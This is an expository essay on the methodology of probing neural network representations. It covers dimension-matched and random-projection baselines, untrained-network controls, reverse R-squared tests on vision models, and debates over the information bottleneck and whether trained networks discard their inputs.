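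Yao and colleagues checked whether the reduction lost anything important by comparing it with the full width. The probe's ability to rank rhetorical questions above genuine ones changed by less than one percentage point. They report this only for their simplest probe, whose direction is the average activation for rhetorical questions minus the average for genuine ones. That probe is a poor test of what the discarded components contain because it doesn't rescale directions by their variance. A low-variance direction has little effect on its scores even if it separates the two classes well, but a trained classifier could give that direction a large weight.

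Yao and colleagues also note that the 64th component explained well below 1% of the variance, and each later one must explain even less. But the thousands of later components could together still account for a large share.

### Random projections

In a random projection, the k directions don't depend on the labels or the variance. The experimenter multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix and trains the probe on the k resulting numbers. The average score over many such matrices shows how well the probe does with k randomly chosen directions.

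How much a random projection loses depends on how the activations' variance is distributed. If a layer has D directions of equal variance and the target lies along one of them, a random projection to k dimensions keeps on average k/D of the target variance that a linear probe could explain. Going from 4,096 dimensions to 64 would leave an average R-squared of about 0.016, even if a single neuron encoded the target perfectly. But if the activations vary in only 50 directions, a random projection to 64 dimensions loses nothing, because a linear probe can undo it. So a large loss shows that the activations as a whole are spread over many directions, but the target may still lie along just one.

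Random projections are more useful for judging a reduction that the network has learned. If a learned layer maps 1,024 dimensions to 768 and preserves a quantity better than random maps of the same size, training has made the layer selectively preserve that quantity.

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, made this comparison for CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Its last step is a learned linear projection, from 1,024 to 768 dimensions in the larger version they tested and from 768 to 512 in the smaller. They divided the spatial frequencies of 10,000 images into 12 bands, from coarse shapes to fine detail. They then trained a ridge probe to predict the share of an image's energy in each band, and scored it by the correlation between the predicted and true shares. As a control, they replaced the learned projection with each of 20 random ones of the same size.

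Across the 12 bands, the average correlation for the larger CLIP was 0.520 before the learned projection and 0.518 after it. In both versions of CLIP and at every frequency, the relative loss was within about 3.5 percentage points of the average loss under random projections, and it was not consistently higher or lower. The learned layer therefore preserved frequency information about as well as random projections did. Frequency content may matter little for matching images with text, so the result doesn't show how the layer affects information that does matter for that task.

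The drop from 1,024 to 768 dimensions mattered much less than the choice of layer. In the middle of the larger CLIP, where the activations also have 1,024 dimensions, the average correlation was 0.714.

Kitessa and Zhao report a different result for DINOv2, a vision network trained without text. They compared the average of its last-layer vectors for an image's patches with the single vector that the network uses to summarise the whole image. Both have 768 dimensions. The average correlation was 0.595 for the patch average and 0.508 for the summary vector, and the relative loss was between 10% and 22% in every band. Their random control was a set of rotations, which always gives zero loss because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights the same and so doesn't change a ridge probe's predictions. The finding therefore relies on the two vectors having the same number of dimensions, which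 is a sufficient control.

Kitessa and Zhao used a penalty of 1.0 for every representation, which weakens all these comparisons. The random projections keep the scale of the directions they select, while the learned projection may stretch some directions and shrink others, so the same penalty can affect the two differently. The agreement for CLIP makes a large effect unlikely there. The DINOv2 comparison is more vulnerable to this problem because an average over many patches may differ considerably in scale from a single summary vector.

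Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, studied how language models assign blame. Their stories varied in whether a person had acted intentionally, had been free to choose, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, or had a duty to do so. They used linear probes to try to recover these five facts from the activations of five models, both at full width and after a random projection to 64 dimensions. The full-width probes for intention and duty approached 90% accuracy (chance is 50%) in three of the models. Full-width probes generally did better than probes on the projection. In three models they also did better at most layers than a TF-IDF baseline built from the story text.

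In the first result, 64 arbitrary directions usually weren't enough to retain everything the probe could use. This isn't evidence against a compact encoding, as the single-neuron example shows. The second result compares the full-width activations with the text baseline, so the activations' lead may partly reflect a difference in the number of dimensions. A matched comparison would reduce the TF-IDF features to 64 dimensions as well and compare the two reduced versions.

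### Using the labels, or adding noise

A supervised reduction uses the labels to choose the k directions, so it can keep a low-variance direction that helps predict the labels over a high-variance one that doesn't. Reduced rank regression and greedy neuron selection both work this way.

Reducing the 190 products to the one direction that best predicts y still requires estimating 190 weights by least squares. A second probe on that direction has only one weight, but with 300 examples its expected excess error remains about 1.74s because the error is in the direction itself. The final dimension count doesn't reflect the 190 weights estimated to find that direction. A linear probe for one number always uses one direction, so matching widths of 1 don't show how compact the original encoding was.

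The experimenter also has to choose the directions again within every training set, to avoid the leak that affected the 107 dimensions in the last section.

The opposite approach is to widen the smaller side by adding columns of random noise. Adding 189 independent noise columns of the same variance to the column that holds y lowers its expected R-squared with 300 examples from 0.67 to 0.09, the same as for the 190 products. Ridge regression with the best penalty gives about 0.43 for both. Under the Gaussian assumption, one list is a rotation of the other, so each probe performs equally well on both.

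Padding therefore shows how much of a narrow side's lead comes from having fewer weights to estimate. But it also removes a real benefit of a compact code, which is that the probe needs fewer examples. The result also depends on the scale of the noise, because a ridge probe nearly ignores noise columns with very little variance. And because noise contains no information about the target, padding can't offset the advantage a wider side gets from containing more of that information.

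Shen and colleagues ran a version of this test. They shuffled a group of features among the examples instead of removing it. Shuffling kept the group's width and internal correlations but broke its link to the activations. Shuffling and removal gave closely matching results at every layer. The formula predicts this because they trained on 80% of about 230,000 pairs of features and activations, and at that size, estimating 100 useless weights adds only about 0.05% to the error. The control rules out error from estimating extra weights as an explanation for their results, but it doesn't test the advantage of having more informative columns. That advantage appeared when they reduced the lexical group to 25 components.

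### Curves instead of single scores

The result of a comparison at one width and one sample size depends on those two choices. It is more informative to reduce both the activations and the baseline to k dimensions, train on n samples, and plot the scores for many values of k and n.

The curve over n helps to separate the two biases. In the table for the noisy signs, the list of 190 products rises from 0.09 to 0.66 with more examples, so its low score was an estimation problem. The list of nine products levels off at 0.60 because it lacks a column it needs. If the activations' lead over the baseline shrinks towards zero as examples are added, the baseline probably contains the same usable information in a less compact form. If the lead persists, that suggests the baseline is missing some of it. Voita and Titov's online code condenses such a curve into one number, which doesn't show whether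 the curve was still rising at the end.

Steier's curves show that the number of examples a probe needs doesn't depend only on width. The networks PaiNN and SchNet both have 128 dimensions, but the probe on PaiNN reached an R-squared of 0.296 with 50 molecules, while the probe on SchNet reached only 0.262 with 2,000. PaiNN had been trained to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap and SchNet the total energy, so PaiNN probably represents the gap along stronger directions, which a ridge probe can find from fewer examples. The ranking of the networks with 50 molecules had a rank correlation of 0.964 with the final ranking, and from 500 molecules on the ranking was identical to the final one.

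The two datasets that Yao and colleagues used roughly give two points on such a curve. Trained classifiers clearly outperformed the simple difference of averages on the larger dataset, which had 3,200 training examples, or 50 for each of the 64 weights. They were only slightly better on the smaller one, which had six examples per weight. The datasets also came from different websites and had different kinds of context, so sample size may not be the reason for the difference in results. Training on random subsets of 384 examples from the larger dataset would test whether it is.

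Curves of score against k still depend on how the experimenter reduces the dimensions. The score can level off at a different k for principal components, random directions and supervised directions. The conclusion is more secure if the activations reach a given score with fewer dimensions than the baseline under all three methods, with the penalty retuned at each k. If this happens only with principal components, the reason may just be that the activations encode the target in high-variance directions while the baseline encodes it in low-variance ones.

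## Would an untrained network give the same result?

Even a lead over a feature baseline of the same width doesn't show that training produced the encoding. A network with random weights also computes thousands of nonlinear functions of its input, and a probe may find the target among them. To test for this, researchers run the same inputs through a second network with the same architecture but random weights, and train the same kind of probe on its activations. Width and inputs can't explain a difference between the probes' scores, because they are the same for both networks.

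### Why random weights can be enough

The twenty signs show how this works. Suppose each neuron in a layer multiplies the signs by random, normally distributed weights w1 to w20, adds up the results and squares the sum. Because every sign squared is 1, its output is

a constant + 2w1w2x1x2 + 2w1w3x1x3 + ...

with one term for each pair of signs. Each neuron therefore computes a random mixture of the 190 pairwise products. With N such neurons, where N is at most 190, a linear probe for y has an expected R-squared of N/190. At 190 neurons it can unscramble the mixtures exactly and reach 1, although nobody trained the layer and nothing in it is specific to y.

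Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a general version of this, which builds on earlier work on random features. Let ψ(x, ω) be the output of a neuron with random weights ω on input x, and assume that it never exceeds K in size. Suppose the target z is an average over all possible neurons, each multiplied by some coefficient β:

z(x) = the average over ω of β(ω) × ψ(x, ω),

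where the average of β² is at most R². Now draw d neurons at random and give each one the probe weight β(ω)/d. The probe's output is the average of d random terms that each have mean z(x), so its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. This is the same reason that a larger opinion poll is more accurate. For k targets the errors add up, and the total is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

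d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

R is small for targets that are easy to build from such neurons and large for those that aren't. Some targets can't be built at all. For example, no number of squaring neurons on the twenty signs can produce the product of three signs. The proof also shows only that good probe weights exist. Finding them takes examples, and a probe on 190 random mixtures has as many weights to estimate as a probe on the 190 products.

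### Random encoders in practice

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) tested how well random features work for language tasks. It used networks with random weights to combine pretrained word embeddings into a vector for each sentence. The simplest network multiplied each embedding by a random matrix and pooled the results over the sentence. A linear classifier then used the sentence vectors for ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting paraphrases.

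At about 4,000 dimensions, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on annotated sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken around a month to train but used older word embeddings. Random encoders mostly performed better with more dimensions. For example, one classified questions by type with 87.9% accuracy at 4,096 dimensions and 92.2% at 24,576.

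Training made more difference when word order mattered. The random matrix alone scored 49.8% at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, where chance is 50%. The best random encoder reached 62.9% and SkipThought 69.4%. But the random matrix did better than both trained encoders at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing an encoder with a random one of the same dimension, not just with the narrower word embeddings.

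*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing one chemical reaction after another. A linear probe predicted the molecules' drug-likeness with an R-squared of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one. Training improved the score by at most 0.036 on any of the eleven properties tested. The paper used only one set of random weights, but the result is still a reason for caution about feature baselines. When the test molecules had unfamiliar core structures, the trained activations predicted drug-likeness better than a list of chemical descriptors did, which could easily be mistaken for learned chemistry. These probes couldn't detect what training had changed, even though only the trained network designs good molecules.

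Other methods have the same weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often score these features by having a language model describe each one and testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar scores for trained and randomised language models.

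The difference is clearer when a method can use only a few dimensions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without training a probe on all the dimensions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and randomly initialised versions scored 0.60 to 0.68. The random versions did better than chance because similar words start with similar embeddings, and random projections preserve some of that similarity. The theory predicts such a gap because random features work by combining many neurons. In the squaring layer, one random neuron gives an average R-squared of 1/190, while one neuron of the hand-built network gives 1.

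### The XOR debate

The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. A linear probe that can use only those two features gets at most three of the four combinations right. Some alignment researchers nevertheless suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features linearly, even when it has no obvious use. This would be surprising, because the number of possible XORs grows exponentially with the number of features.

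A sceptic tested the idea on Llama-2-13B with statements about cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes predicted the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly.

A wide network might contain such combinations by chance. To check, the experimenter shuffled the entries of Llama's weight matrices, which erases what the model learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes on the shuffled model could still read each feature separately, but unlike probes on the trained model, they didn't beat the 75% accuracy on the XOR that the two features alone allow.

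This is consistent with the theorem, because the XOR may have been too hard to find in the shuffled model. The probes had about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions. In a toy experiment with random networks, probes could read XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Real language models do store features redundantly, though maybe not to that extent.

The trained model might still have produced the XOR as a by-product. If it processes "Alice" slightly differently when the sentence contains "not", perhaps because both features rely on some of the same neurons, a probe can use the difference. Or the model might routinely combine "not" with other features because negation changes what they imply. The evidence is also mixed, since an attempt to replicate the finding on another model and a different pair of features reached only 75% accuracy.

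The XOR contributed little to the activations' variance. The two separate features appeared along the first and third principal components, while the XOR became visible only from about the sixth. So when a trained network beats an untrained one, training has made the quantity readable, but the quantity may still be a minor side effect.

### Three tests beyond the probe

Kutluozen and colleagues measure how prominent a quantity is in a network's activations. They study images generated from known factors, such as object positions, and distinguish two ways a linear probe for those factors can succeed. In what they call a linear world model, the factors account for most of the variance of the activations. In a kernel machine, the activations are a rich set of nonlinear features from which a probe can recover the factors, but most of the variance is unrelated to the factors.

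Their first test, reverse predictivity, runs the probe backwards. It predicts the activations f(x) from the factors z(x) by least squares, with a weight matrix W and an intercept μ, and computes

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. This is the share of the activations' total variance that is linear in the factors. Suppose a layer of width 768 holds 12 factors in 12 directions and unrelated quantities in the other 756, all with equal variance. A forward probe recovers the factors perfectly, but reverse R² is only 12/768, or about 0.016.

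Reverse R² has a ceiling. A linear function of r independent factors can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions contain more variance than the r leading principal components. The ceiling is therefore

C = (λ1 + ... + λr) / (λ1 + λ2 + ...),

where the λ are the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Dividing reverse R² by C gives the share of the attainable variance that the factors take up.

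The second test, spectral concentration, checks whether the leading components are linear in the factors. It rescales each of the r leading components to variance 1, then averages the share of variance that the factors explain in each. The third test trains a forward probe on images in one visual style and evaluates it on the same kind of scene in another style.

The table shows the results of the first two tests on vectors from the twenty signs, with y as the only factor. A forward linear probe for y has an R-squared of 1 on all of them.

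| What the vector holds | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 190 pairwise products | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 on average |
| The ten right products | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 on average |
| The first hidden layer | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| The second hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 20 signs with y alongside | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

A very wide layer of random squaring neurons has about the same reverse R² as the 190 products, so reverse R² easily distinguishes it from the second hidden layer. The share of the ceiling is 1 for both layers, so it can't distinguish them. When all directions have equal variance, no direction can do better than the one that holds y. Kutluozen and colleagues report the share of the ceiling next to the raw value, without which the share would be misleading.

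### The simulation

To check the tests on a case with a known answer, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors uniformly from a square and converted them into 256 cosine waves with random frequencies. They fed these waves to a small nonlinear network, which they either left untrained or trained so that a linear readout of its last layer gave the two factors.

In the untrained networks, forward R² rose with width and was close to 1 by about 100 neurons. Above that width, forward R² didn't distinguish untrained networks from trained ones. Reverse R² in the untrained networks levelled off near 0.2.

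The trained networks' results depended on whether training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. At width 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 either way, but reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest this is because a readout needs large weights to use a direction with little variance, so penalising large weights pushes the factors into directions with more variance. With weight decay, two components contained 99.6% of the variance.

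The other measures distinguished the trained and untrained networks less clearly at this width. Spectral concentration was 0.71 for the untrained network, and its probe also transferred fairly well to factor values outside the training range. The untrained network's two leading components held about 25% of the variance, so a reverse R² near 0.2 is already about four-fifths of the maximum possible value.

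### A trained vision network

The main experiment used DINOv3, a vision network trained on images without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the factors were their 12 position coordinates. The table compares the 768-dimensional vector that the middle-sized DINOv3 produces to summarise an image with the same vector from an untrained copy. The component counts are for the underwater scenes only.

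| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², same penalty for both | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty tuned for each | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Components holding 90% of the predictable variance | 17 | 55–59 |
| Correlation of predicted and true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

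The first two rows show how using the same ridge penalty for trained and untrained networks can exaggerate the effect of training. The untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the penalty shrank their probes' predictions much more. Tuning the penalty doubled the untrained score. The gap in reverse R² between trained and untrained networks is about tenfold and doesn't depend on the choice of penalty.

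Five other vision transformers, including CLIP, also had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies. So did DINOv3 and CLIP on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. ResNet-50, which has a different architecture and 2,048 dimensions, shows why the forward probe isn't enough. Its untrained version predicted the positions slightly better than the trained one (0.95 against 0.93), but its reverse R² was lower (0.22 against 0.33).

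Kutluozen and colleagues consider the transfer between styles their strongest evidence for DINOv3, because the trained network still outperformed the untrained one when the style changed. The test is less reliable for other networks. Untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as trained CLIP (0.31 against 0.34), and untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained version.

Raw pixels provide a third baseline. On the same scenes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, forward R² was 0.995 and reverse R² was 0.17, or 42% of the ceiling. So DINOv3 makes the positions far more prominent than an untrained copy does, but hardly more than they already are in the image. Its lead over the untrained copy may largely mean that random weights obscure the positions and training keeps them accessible.

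### When the untrained network scores higher

On three standard sets of images showing a single object on a plain background, the untrained networks often had a higher reverse R² than the trained ones. The values below give reverse R² as trained / untrained.

| Images | Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
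| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 |

In such simple pictures, position, size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. A random network whose output stays close to its input can therefore have a high reverse R² without learning anything. On dSprites, untrained DINOv3 had a participation ratio of only 1.9. The factors predicted most of its variance, but recovering all the factors from so few strong directions is hard, which would explain the forward R² of 0.16.

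Accounting for the ceiling changes the result on MPI3D. Trained DINOv3 reached 53% of its ceiling there and the untrained copy 42%, because nearly all of the untrained network's variance was in its leading components. On dSprites, the ceilings were about equal, so the untrained network stayed ahead. For two of the six pairs in the table, converting the same factors to numbers in a different way also changed which network had the higher reverse R².

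### Prominent or compact?

A high reverse R² for a few factors is good evidence that the activations contain little else, but a low value gives almost no information about how many dimensions the factors occupy. In the example with the 768-wide layer, reverse R² was only 0.016 even though the 12 factors occupied just 12 directions.

From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 models tested, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger networks may represent more things besides positions, so the fall in reverse R² doesn't show that they need more dimensions for positions.

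The difference between 17 components in the trained network and 55–59 in the untrained one reflects how the information is arranged. The directions that a linear probe uses lie closer to the leading components in the trained network, so an experimenter who keeps only those components loses less information. This does not mean the trained network uses 40 fewer dimensions, because a linear probe for 12 coordinates uses at most 12 directions in either network.

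Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that curved and superposed codes score low. When an angle θ is encoded as eight harmonics, reverse R² is only 0.11 if the factor is θ itself and 0.25 if it is the pair cos θ and sin θ. Factors that are in superposition or only occasionally active may contribute little variance even if the network relies on them. The experiments also covered only vision networks, although the tests would work on language models if the experimenter specified the factors.

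A more direct control for a claim of compactness is to add untrained networks to the last section's curves of score against k, using several sets of random weights and tuning the penalty for each. Random features can match a trained network at full width but score much lower at k = 10.

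## Does the network discard its inputs or only rearrange them?

A trained network can beat every baseline described so far and still preserve its whole input. With the twenty signs, a linear probe predicted y equally well from a layer that had lost most of the input and from a vector that kept all of it. If a decoder can recover the raw input from a layer, the layer hasn't compressed that input, however easily a probe can predict the target.

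### The information bottleneck

A representation T of an input X is sufficient for a target Y if it keeps everything that X reveals about Y, so that I(T; Y) = I(X; Y), where I is mutual information. It is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X; T). Exact solutions exist only for special distributions, so Tishby and colleagues proposed a trade-off in 1999, the information bottleneck. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write it as choosing T to minimise

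I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y),

where β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the target is worth.

With β = 2 and the bit counts from the table for the twenty signs, this comes to −2.7 for the second hidden layer, 9.6 for the first hidden layer, and 14.6 for the 20 signs with y alongside. For any β above 1, no representation does better than the second hidden layer, because it holds only y. For β below 1, the best representation keeps no information at all.

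Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that ordinary training finds such representations by itself. They trained small networks on 12 binary inputs, sorted each neuron's activations into 30 bins, and calculated both information terms throughout training. Information about the label rose in a short first phase, and information about the input fell in a much longer second one. They believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the original tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, with ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. The hidden layers then showed no compression phase. As the weights grow, tanh outputs crowd into the two outermost bins, so the binned information falls even if the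 outputs still differ. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that generalised well without compressing and others that compressed while overfitting. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a response to their paper accused them of not knowing how to estimate mutual information. Saxe and colleagues maintain that the disagreement is about the assumed bins or noise, and that a better estimator wouldn't settle it.

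Because the trained networks have no bins and add no noise, the mutual information between input and layer is typically infinite when the inputs are continuous. With finitely many inputs, it equals the input's entropy unless two inputs produce exactly the same activations. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls the quantity "provably vacuous" for such networks and shows that the binned version measured how tightly inputs of the same class cluster.

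Language models have the same problem. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations, at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. So by the ordinary measure, a language model discards nothing about its prompt.

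### A copying network as the baseline

The alternative is to measure usable information, which is the information a chosen family of probes can recover. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) redefined sufficiency and minimality in these terms. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, apply a similar idea to networks after training and call it the functional information bottleneck.

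They were testing a claim from neuroscience. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, had argued that ordinary networks learn to represent uncertainty even when their only training feedback is the correct answer. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate a stimulus from two noisy cues, froze its hidden layer, and used that layer in a larger network that also received a third cue. Once its remaining weights were trained, the larger network combined all three cues almost optimally. Doing so requires giving less weight to less reliable cues, so the frozen layer must have preserved how reliable the first two were. Kalburge and Lengyel object that a layer that simply copied the two cues would also have passed this test.

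The target in their own experiments is the posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to each possible value of the hidden quantity after seeing the inputs. They used three tasks:

- In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same stimulus with random spike counts. Each group has a gain that changes from trial to trial, and a higher gain means more spikes and a more reliable cue. The network estimates the stimulus.
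- In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a stimulus of its own, and the network estimates the sum of the two.
- In Kalman filtering, a hidden position drifts randomly for 40 steps, and the network receives a noisy measurement at each step. The noise level differs between sequences, and the network isn't told what it is. It estimates the current position. The Kalman filter, which solves this optimally when the noise level is known, keeps a running estimate and gives each new measurement a weight that depends on its reliability.

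The networks for the first two tasks had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons and a linear output. The filtering network was recurrent and carried 13 hidden units from each step to the next.

Kalburge and Lengyel then froze each network and trained two nonlinear probes on its hidden activations, one to predict the whole posterior, divided into 200 to 300 bins, and the other to reconstruct all 100 spike counts. For the filtering network, they trained separate input probes to recover the measurement from 0, 1, 2, 4 or 7 steps earlier. If a hidden layer computes the posterior and discards other information about the input, the posterior probe should perform well and the input probe badly.

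Kalburge and Lengyel compared the results with two constructed codes. The first, a copying network, passes the spike counts into its hidden layer unchanged. For filtering, it stores the last 13 measurements, the fewest a filter needs to almost exactly match one with unlimited memory. The second, an ideal probabilistic code, has as many units as the trained network's hidden layer, but they calculate the activity of those units from the posterior alone, so that weighted sums of the activity give the logarithms of the probabilities.

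The feedforward networks made good estimates, and the probe could read the posterior from their hidden layers reasonably well. But the input probe reconstructed the spike counts about as well from these layers as from the copying network. This was also the case when Kalburge and Lengyel trained the networks on some gains and tested them on others, with a partial exception. Networks trained only on the two lowest gains, especially those for cue combination, gradually lost information about the inputs, but they lost the uncertainty too. By the end, the posterior probe did about as well as a reference that knows the posterior's mean but assumes the same variance on every trial. (The line for this reference is probably a little too high, because they set the fixed variance to the harmonic mean of the true ones, and the ordinary mean gives a lower loss under the measure used for the probe.)

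The recurrent networks did discard some of their input, particularly older measurements, but far less than the ideal code did. The difference is still substantial at a lag of seven steps, although the plot's logarithmic scale makes the two look tied there. The posterior was also considerably harder to read from these networks than from either constructed code. During training, the posterior became even harder to read, while the measurements became easier to recover. The networks' estimates were still accurate. Reducing the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 didn't change the pattern.

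### Deleted, or moved out of the way?

Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish two kinds of compression. In representational compression, the layer irreversibly loses input information that isn't needed for the posterior. In readout compression, the posterior lies in a linear subspace, and the rest of the input remains in directions that the readout doesn't use. A compact encoding requires only readout compression, as in the example with y alongside the 20 signs, so the input probe's success doesn't rule out a compact encoding.

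To look for readout compression, they compared a linear posterior probe with the nonlinear one. In cue combination the linear probe did about equally well, but the same was true on the copying network. The algebra shows why. Suppose all the neurons have Gaussian tuning curves of width w that cover the range of stimuli evenly, and that neuron i, with preferred stimulus s_i, fires n_i spikes. Let N be the total number of spikes in both groups, and let A be the sum of all the products n_i × s_i. The posterior is then a normal distribution with

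mean = A / N and variance = w² / N.

The log posterior at a stimulus z is (Az − Nz²/2) / w² plus a constant. Both A and N are weighted sums of the spike counts, so two linear projections of the raw input already determine the posterior. Even the copying network therefore has readout compression by this definition, and the linear probe's success isn't evidence that training did anything.

Coordinate transformation is a better test because the posterior depends on a separate ratio for each group, which no weighted sum of the counts can produce. The gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was smaller on the trained networks than on the copying network, but larger than on the ideal code. It was not significantly different from the gap on untrained networks, so random nonlinear neurons may be enough to explain it. There was little sign of a linear subspace in Kalman filtering.

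None of these comparisons counts dimensions, because a linear probe that predicts 209 bins can use every direction in the hidden layer. Showing how few directions are enough would require reduced-rank regression or a similar method.

### Did anything force the networks to compress?

The feedforward networks had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs. Even with random weights, about half of the units are active on any trial, and each active unit gives a weighted sum of the counts. These sums provide about 100 equations for 100 unknowns, roughly enough to recover every count. The training loss rewards a correct estimate and doesn't penalise keeping information that the estimate doesn't need.

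In cue combination, the network could have compressed its inputs even at full width, because all 200 units could have been functions of the two sums A and N. In coordinate transformation, no single layer of ReLU neurons can match the ideal code, which holds only the mean and variance of the combined posterior. Those involve ratios, and an active ReLU neuron can compute only a weighted sum. The best such a layer could do is keep A and N for each group, which is four numbers. Part of the network's distance from the ideal code was therefore unavoidable, but four is still far fewer than 100, so the finding that the network kept nearly everything still holds.

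Kalburge and Lengyel partly address the objection about width by shrinking the cue-combination layer in steps from 200 units to 6. The smaller networks kept less of the input, but they also lost information about the uncertainty, and their estimates became much worse. They argue that if networks could learn a probabilistic code, performance should hardly change until there were fewer units than sufficient statistics, which they put at four. They overlook the output neuron, which can only take a weighted sum of the hidden units, although the best estimate is the ratio A/N. Six ReLU neurons can encode A and N perfectly and still give a poor approximation of their ratio. Adding a second, wide hidden layer after the narrow one would show whether the encoding or the division causes the poor estimates.

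The result with five recurrent units has a similar weakness. Because the noise level is unknown, an exact filter needs nine numbers: a running estimate for each of the five possible levels, and four more for the relative odds of the levels. No continuous code can fit nine independent numbers into five units, so a network of this size could not have matched the exact filter, though an approximate filter could use fewer numbers.

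Depth may matter more than width. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) reports clear cases of networks that discard information, measured with small nonlinear decoders. In the main task, a network sees the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target, and has to choose the target that matches the board's dominant colour. The dominant colour is an intermediate quantity that the network needs only until it has picked a side. In a network with five hidden layers, narrowing from 10 units to 3, a decoder found almost no information about the dominant colour in the last layer, but the full one bit about the side. Kalburge and Lengyel tested only feedforward networks with a single hidden layer, which had no equivalent of these later layers. They list depth, dropout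 and added noise among the factors that might encourage compression.

### How strong should the input probe be?

Kalburge and Lengyel made their input probe strong so that it would miss as little as possible. They acknowledge, however, that if only a very large probe can reconstruct the inputs, a simpler circuit reading the same layer may in effect be unable to recover them.

A strong enough decoder can always recover a language model's input. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts exactly from the activations at every position of one layer. They work from left to right, running the model on the tokens recovered so far plus each candidate for the next one until the activations match. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. The search took about 27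 seconds per token and required the model's weights. Later layers can't carry out such a search, so its success shows that the activations still contain the text, but not that the network can use it. Minimality is therefore a meaningful test for a language model only if the experimenter first specifies what kind of decoder counts.

### Is minimality a fair demand?

Many modern networks have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, so information passes through a block unless the block cancels it. This makes discarding information harder but doesn't prevent it. Kleinman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, which has residual connections, on photographs from ten numbered classes to tell only whether the class number was odd or even. Usable information about the exact class first rose, then fell until the last layer held no more of it than the odd-or-even answer provides.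 The fall occurred with batches of up to 128 images but not with larger ones, and an initial learning rate of 0.01 was too low to produce it.

A network can also perform well without discarding any information about its input until the end. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image classifier built so that the input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer. On ImageNet, it was as accurate as standard residual networks with a similar number of layers. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that good generalisation requires compression in the hidden layers.

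Minimality also makes less sense if the network has several uses for its input. A language model's activations at one word help predict the next word but also supply information to later positions, which may need details that don't matter yet. Kalburge and Lengyel accept that irreversible compression may be a bad strategy when future tasks are uncertain, and they require it only of specific circuits, not of a whole brain. A network can also retain information from an earlier task. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained their checkerboard networks to report the colour and then switched them to reporting the side, the colour remained readable in the last layer.

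For such a network, a fairer test of minimality would cover only the subspace that holds the quantity. The experimenter would find the few directions a linear probe uses to decode the quantity, project the activations onto them, and train a second probe to predict the input from the projection. If the second probe recovers only what the quantity implies about the input, those directions hold a compact code, regardless of what the rest of the layer retains.

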